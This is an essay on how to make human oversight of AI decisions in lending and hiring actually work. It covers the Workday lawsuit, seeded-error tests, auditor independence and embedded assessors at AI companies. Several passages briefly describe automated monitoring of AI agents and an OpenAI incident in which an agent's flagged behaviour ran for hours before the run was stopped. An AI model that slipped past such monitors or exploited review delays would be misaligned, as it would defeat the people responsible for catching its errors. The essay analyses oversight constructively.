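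American discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and employers' "agents". In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could plausibly be an agent, since its customers had allegedly delegated the rejecting and advancing of candidates to it (Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). She distinguished this from an employer using a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, where the company that made the spreadsheet software wouldn't be liable.

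Mobley's remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. In May 2025, Lin provisionally let people over 40 join the age claim. In June 2026, she refused to dismiss most of the newer claims, including the claim that the software screens out disabled people by using signs such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday says its software looks only at qualifications and doesn't make hiring decisions.

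More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and reject wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argued that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people, and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

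Workday's defence relies partly on human oversight, because it says its customers' staff make the decisions. Chang argues that this shouldn't protect a vendor if recruiters almost never override the software's recommendations, since those recommendations then work like automatic rejections. Applicants could support this argument with the vendor's own marketing, such as a claim that the software cuts recruiters' screening time by a certain percentage.

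This would make token oversight a poor legal defence. But if courts relied on override rates, vendors might encourage customers to change more recommendations, including correct ones. Planting errors among the recommendations and checking whether recruiters catch them would give better evidence of whether they were exercising judgement.

The age claim also has a legal weakness. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have ruled that the age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, although the court hearing Mobley's case took the opposite view in 2017. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make disparate-impact cases a low priority, but that order doesn't stop private lawsuits. Chang notes that under rules California adopted in October 2025, an employer's agents include companies that use automated systems to do work traditionally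 done by the employer.

Even if Mobley wins, some oversight vendors would probably avoid liability. A company that sells only a review screen for someone else's AI looks more like a maker of spreadsheet software than an employer's agent. A staffing firm whose reviewers accept or reject candidates for an employer looks much more like an agent.

### Who pays when oversight fails

A contract can move much of this risk back to the customer. It might require the lender to check every output, train its officers and comply with the law. It might also require the lender to cover the vendor's costs if an applicant sues, which is called an indemnity. The AI Act leaves room for some of this, because a provider can identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out.

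Giving these duties to the lender partly makes sense, because only the lender can decide how many applications an officer handles in a day. But the vendor designs the screen and may know which kinds of application the AI gets wrong. If the lender pays for all the resulting legal claims, the vendor has less reason to fix the screen or the AI's errors.

Suppose a vendor could spend €200,000 on a better screen that would prevent €500,000 in legal claims. If the vendor had to pay half of those claims, the new screen would save it €250,000, which is more than the screen costs. If its contracts make customers pay all of them, the vendor saves nothing on claims and will improve the screen only if that brings in enough extra sales.

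Such a contract can't stop an applicant from suing the vendor, because the applicant never signed it. It can only determine who pays in the end. Chang sees this as a reasonable way for businesses to share risk, and notes that Workday already negotiates indemnities with its customers. A large bank might well refuse to cover its vendor's mistakes, while a small lender is more likely to accept the standard terms.

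### Penalties and revenue

accessiBe doesn't publish its revenue. GetLatka's *accessiBe revenue & funding* estimates it at $51.3 million a year as of October 2024, so the $1 million payment was about 2% of that, or one week's sales. Similarweb's *accessiBe Market Share Analysis for November 2025* (2025) gives a range of $25 million to $50 million, which would make it one to two weeks' sales. GetLatka also counts about 110,800 customers. Divided equally among them, the payment would be $9 each, for a product that cost most of them $490 a year.

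A company commenting on the settlement asked for a larger payment. The FTC (2025) declined, replying that the remedy also included the order's restrictions on future advertising. Those restrictions could cost accessiBe more than the payment did if customers bought the product mainly because it promised compliance. Each violation of the order could also cost accessiBe up to $51,744, about the price of 106 standard subscriptions.

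Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). Pieces would have faced at most $40,000 if a court had counted one violation for each of the four hospitals, and far more if it had counted every advertisement or every summary.

The EU AI Act allows much larger fines. Once the high-risk duties apply, a provider or deployer that breaks them could owe up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies. But those fines wouldn't apply to a company that sells only a review screen.

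## What would make the market reward oversight that works?

A vendor that publishes its catch rate takes a risk that competitors who publish nothing avoid, because regulators can challenge the number. A law could remove this disadvantage by making every vendor or lender publish one. Other proposals would change who hires the auditors, what outsiders can see and who pays for missed errors. Most of these proposals are untested on human oversight of AI, so the evidence comes largely from other industries.

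### A required seeded-error test

Some regulators already plant errors to test people. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto live airport X-ray images to measure how often screeners spot them, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. American clinical laboratories must process test samples without knowing the correct results, or face sanctions. The airport tests may also improve screening. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020) cites research in which projected threats made screeners more vigilant.

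A lender could run a similar test in five steps:

1. Someone outside the review team collects old applications with a clear right answer, and changes the names and other identifying details.
2. That person attaches a wrong AI recommendation to some of them and a correct one to the rest.
3. The review software mixes them into the officers' normal queue over several weeks, without reducing the usual workload.
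4. When an officer has decided a planted case, the software removes it, so nobody receives a letter or a loan.
5. The lender publishes the share of wrong recommendations the officers caught, the share of correct ones they overturned, and how many cases each officer handled a day.

The fourth step deals with the Spanish agency AESIA's concern that errors planted during live use could cause real ones. This step would be harder in a hospital, where a doctor might act on a planted result before the software could remove it.

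This is more demanding than most proposed checks of Article 14. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests confirming that a person can take control of the system and that the organisation has documented its oversight. It also suggests assessing whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. An auditor could make that assessment by planting errors, or just by watching an officer press the override button.

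AI companies haven't published such tests of their own safety reviewers either. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, and that people review about 50 of them. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate this human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Anthropic's Claude Code experiment tested paid outsiders rather than the staff who review flagged records.

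### What 100 planted errors can show

Suppose the lender plants 100 errors and its officers catch 60. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% range extends about twice that far on either side of 60%, so the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%.

That isn't precise enough to tell this team from a rival that caught 70 out of 100, because the 10-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 13 points. With 400 planted errors each, the margin would fall to about 7 points, and the lender could be fairly confident that a rival with the same 10-point lead was better. Results for individual officers are much less reliable. An officer who catches 6 out of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%, so the lender shouldn't use a test this small to rank or punish people.

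The planted cases with correct recommendations matter too, because officers could catch every error by overturning everything. Suppose the officers wrongly overturn 4 of 400 correct recommendations, which is 1%, with a range of roughly 0.4% to 2.5%. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and officers catch 60% of those errors, review reduces total errors as long as officers overturn fewer than 3.2% of correct recommendations. The whole range is below 3.2%, so this team seems to be doing more good than harm.

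The test needn't take much staff time. At five minutes each, 500 planted cases would take officers about 42 hours. Preparing the wrong recommendations would add 50 hours if each took half an hour. A lender that carefully reviews 10,000 applications a month spends about 10,000 hours a year on review, so an annual test would add about 1%.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* is less optimistic about cost. It points out that such studies need people trained in psychology or similar fields, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after the AI or the staff change. It suggests that an auditor could start with a checklist and test people if the answers are unclear. But officers can be inattentive even when the checklist answers are clear. In lending, where there are many similar cases,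 it makes more sense to start with the test.

A catch rate also leaves out errors that no single application reveals. If the AI slightly favors men, each refusal of a woman may look reasonable, and an officer would have to compare hundreds of decisions to see the pattern. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who correct individual outputs from people who watch for problems across many decisions. The lender would need both, and planting errors in an officer's queue tests only the first group.

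### Easy errors and recognisable ones

A vendor that writes its own test will be tempted to plant easy errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) shows how much the choice of errors can matter. Litvak planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems, including two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems combined caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

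People may not have the same blind spot, but loan officers could easily miss an omission, such as a second salary the AI left out of its summary. A vendor could then raise its published catch rate by planting only visible mistakes, so an outside body should write the errors and give every vendor the same mix. Litvak didn't measure how often the systems reported errors that weren't there, so even the best score doesn't show that a tool is useful.

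Officers might also learn to recognise planted cases. Suppose they catch 40% of real errors, but recognise a third of the planted ones and always mark those correctly. Their measured catch rate would be 1/3 + 2/3 × 40%, or 60%. Designers of airport tests try to prevent this by making sure that a projected weapon doesn't overlap with objects already in the bag and has the same visual distortions as a real scan. A lender would have to match details such as dates, spelling mistakes and the usual layout of payslips.

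People can behave differently when they know a test is under way, even if they can't tell which cases are part of it. *Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985), a study of 13 American laboratories, found that the laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests than with routine ones. Pistillo and colleagues also expect seeded tests to overstate how well reviewers perform in ordinary work. Planting a few errors throughout the year, instead of many in one announced week, would reduce this overstatement.

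Real errors are a useful check on the result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether someone found each defect during review, afterwards, or only once the product was in use. Suppose a lender's officers catch 60% of planted errors but only 40% of known real ones. The planted errors were then probably too easy or too recognisable. The true catch rate is probably lower still, because the lender's records leave out errors that nobody found.

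Override rates can expose the worst cases of failed oversight. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) puts it, someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says." But a reasonable override rate doesn't prove that someone is reviewing.

### Who hires and checks the auditor?

Even a well-designed test is little use if the auditor wants to please the lender. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal with contributors from more than 20 organisations, is mainly about companies that develop the most advanced AI, but its rules for auditors would suit audits of lenders too. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and their contracts would be standardised so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. There would also be a waiting period for people moving between auditing and the AI industry.

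It also calls for a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. The PCAOB's record suggests that such a body helps find poor work but doesn't eliminate it. In 2023, its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The figure for all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors chose many audits for their risk. Companies also still choose and pay their financial auditors, more than 20 years after the reform.

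*Frontier AI Auditing* says only that alternative ways of paying auditors should be "urgently explored". The Gujarat pollution experiment supports going further by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and re-checking their work. For lenders, re-checking would mean having a second auditor repeat some of the seeded-error tests.

Random assignment could go badly if there are too few competent auditors, because a lender might get someone who knows nothing about credit. Accreditation by sector would help, as would letting auditors form teams, which the proposal recommends. But auditors also need proven methods. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that includes interviews, a scoring guide and a report template. The researchers tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating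 housing help, and found problems in both. They also interviewed six experts about the method. They assumed, but did not test, that better processes lead to better results.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes labelling each audit with one of four assurance levels, based on how much the auditor took on trust. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lowest level and can rule out major deception at the highest, although the top two levels aren't feasible yet, according to the paper. An audit's conclusions would lapse when their assumptions stopped being true. For the lender, that could mean repeating the seeded-error test after a new version of the AI arrives or officers' caseloads double.

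The proposal's contributors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and could gain work and influence from these rules. That's a reason to examine the details, but the case for independent payment is based on evidence from other industries.

### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An auditor needs access to the lender's review queue, to plant errors in it, and to the loan officers, to ask what happens when they miss a quota. Two AI companies have recently let outside assessors work inside their offices. These assessors study the companies' models and safety practices rather than loan officers, but the terms of their access show what a company will accept when no law requires it.

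Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had begun receiving "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its own terms in detail.

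| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, but Anthropic provides free use of its AI | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have | A few models, plus selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
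| Right to comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they are justified | Transluce can say whether they affected its conclusions |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI sees the report first, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Length | Eleven weeks for METR's first assessment | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended in early 2027 |

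*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the publication terms for METR from Anthropic's announcement. METR doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their staff, according to a Chinese report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies. Both arrangements therefore avoid the most obvious conflict of interest in ordinary auditing, where the client pays the auditor.

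OpenAI has more control over its assessors. It must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it can ask assessors to delay publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, as NPR points out in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

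Transluce did win two useful protections. It will report which access requests OpenAI refused and give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes a four-month project with six staff, similarly treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Readers who know what an assessor couldn't see are less likely to mistake a partial inspection for a full one.

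Broad access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR published its first assessment under the Anthropic arrangement on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped midway. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, said it had disclosed every redaction important to its conclusions. Redactions may protect real secrets, but they leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

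Neither company has to keep its assessors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, September 2026) argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, and that METR's staff had close social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's reports, but the arrangement is still voluntary. Transluce's published terms don't specify whether OpenAI can end the pilot early. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

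A lender could reasonably object to letting outsiders read its customers' files. To meet that objection, auditors could plant fictional applicants and work on the lender's premises without copying any data. A law or a regulator would have to require this access for it to last, because a lender with poor results has the most reason to end it.

### Making the reviewer pay for missed errors

A review firm could promise to pay the lender for each error it misses. Bauer argues that such a promise can show that human oversight is real when paperwork can't, because a careless firm would have to pay too often. The payment has to exceed the loss from an error, since the lender discovers only some of the missed errors. If an error costs the lender €500 and the lender can prove one in four, the firm must promise €500 / 0.25 = €2,000 per proven error to cover the full loss on average.

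This example uses the earlier prices of €6 per case for careful review and €0.50 for click-through review, with catch rates of 70% and 20%. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the careful firm misses errors in 1.5% of cases and the careless firm in 4%. The table shows each firm's average cost per case.

| | Careful firm | Click-through firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of review | €6.00 | €0.50 |
| Total cost if it pays €500 per proven error | €7.88 | €5.50 |
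| Total cost if it pays €2,000 per proven error | €13.50 | €20.50 |

With the smaller payment, the careless firm can still charge less. With the larger one, careful review becomes the cheaper service to provide.

A court might not enforce the larger payment, because it is four times the actual loss. English courts reject a payment for breaking a contract if it is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interests, which can go beyond money lost. In 2015, the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 parking charge because the operator had a legitimate interest in running its parking scheme. Bauer models what would happen if courts recognised a similar interest in keeping human oversight effective, but knows of no court that has done so. American courts tie such payments more closely to losses.

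The firm must also be able to pay. At 100,000 cases a year, the careful firm in the example would owe about €750,000. An insurer could cover this, but Bauer notes that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Without insurance, the firm can keep its promise only as far as its own money allows.

Planted errors avoid most of these problems because the lender knows about every one. The lender could pay €7 per case if the firm catches at least 60 of 100 planted errors, and €3 if it doesn't. A firm with a true catch rate of 70% would fail only about 1% of the time, and one with a rate of 20% would almost never pass. Courts would be less likely to object to this than to a penalty for breaking the contract, because it sets the price of the work. In Bauer's model, parties can likewise get around the enforcement problem by rewriting such promises as main obligations.

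But a lender that only wants a complete log won't ask for such a contract. Regulators could require one, or legislators could make lenders pay for more of the harm to applicants, which would give lenders a reason to pass the cost of missed errors on to their review firms.

### The case for markets

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that insurers, auditors, investors and large customers can provide much of the incentive for oversight that works. Companies are reluctant to buy AI, it argues, because they already worry about its risks and don't know how to measure them, so anyone who can measure and reduce those risks has a service to sell.

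They express the value of an AI project as:

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the profit the company expects, σ(X) is how uncertain that profit is, and λ is how much the company dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a lender expects its loan-screening system to earn €1 million, with an uncertainty of €600,000, and λ is 1. The project is worth €400,000 to the lender. Now suppose the lender sees a published catch rate and concludes that costly mistakes are less likely. If the uncertainty falls to €400,000, the project's value rises to €600,000. The lender would pay up to €200,000 for that reassurance even if no law required it.

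Insurance can put day-to-day pressure on companies to make oversight work. When premiums for commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas rose, owners installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. An insurer could similarly charge a lender less if its loan officers did well at catching errors planted in the AI's output to test them. Large buyers, such as public agencies, could also refuse to buy review services from a firm that doesn't publish the share of errors its reviewers catch.

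This argument is strong where mistakes cost the buyer money, but weaker for wrong refusals, because E(X) leaves out the applicant's loss. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge this gap and don't claim that market forces alone can protect society. They also list practical obstacles to insurance. AI systems are hard to inspect, liability law is unsettled, and many companies rely on the same few models, so one flaw could produce claims from all of them at once. The exclusions of January 2026 suggest that some insurers would still rather avoid the risk than price it.

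### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that the government decide what result it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would check the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that fell short.

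The government might require that no more than 2.5% of lending decisions be wrong after review. One private regulator might limit officers' caseloads, while another might use AI monitors and inspect only a sample. The regulators would compete to find the cheapest method that met the target, and could change methods faster than legislators can change a law.

Private regulators might compete on leniency, as New York's emissions-testing garages seem to have done. Hadfield and Clark would have the government judge them by results, which would work only if it could measure those results. Regular, independent seeded-error tests would put a lenient regulator's licence at risk. If the government looked only at procedures, lenders would have good reason to choose the regulator that asked the least of them.

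In the United States, the closest proposals involve "independent verification organisations", private bodies that would check AI developers. Pistillo and colleagues cite existing and proposed laws to establish them, including the proposed federal FRONTIER Act. An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given developers certified by such bodies a defence in some injury lawsuits. The defence would have made certification worth buying, but it could also have protected a developer whose certifier was careless. These proposals focus on AI developers, so they could easily fail to cover a lender's review firm.

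In September 2025, the British government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* promised to bring organisations together to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for an AI assurance profession, as groundwork for possible certification. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Better training could help, as it seems to have done in factory audits, but a voluntary code doesn't change who chooses and pays the auditor.

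### When no reviewer can do the job

None of these incentives can help if a task is impossible. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that some oversight may be beyond human ability, and warn that bad arrangements can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch AI agents' errors from the finished output alone, so someone has to supervise the agent as it works.

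Speed alone can make that impractical. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an AI agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after the review began, and an agent can do a lot in that time.

Some critics would bar AI from such uses. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a narrower restriction. AI companies would list decisions that only people may make, such as whether to start a large training run or deploy a model internally. They would test those people with deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents, to check that they weren't approving everything.

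Banning an AI system because nobody can check its work can also do harm. If the system makes fewer mistakes than people do, the ban would lead to more mistakes. For decisions that have to happen faster than a competent person could review them, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes instead that the organisation set limits in advance and let the system act alone within them. A bank might let software block suspicious card payments immediately, but only up to a certain amount and with a quick way for customers to reverse the block.

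Seeded-error tests could help regulators choose between these options. If a lender's officers introduce more errors than they correct, even with a reasonable workload and proper training, the lender shouldn't be able to cite their review as a safeguard. The lender would have to show that the AI is accurate and fair enough to use without them, or stop using it for those decisions.
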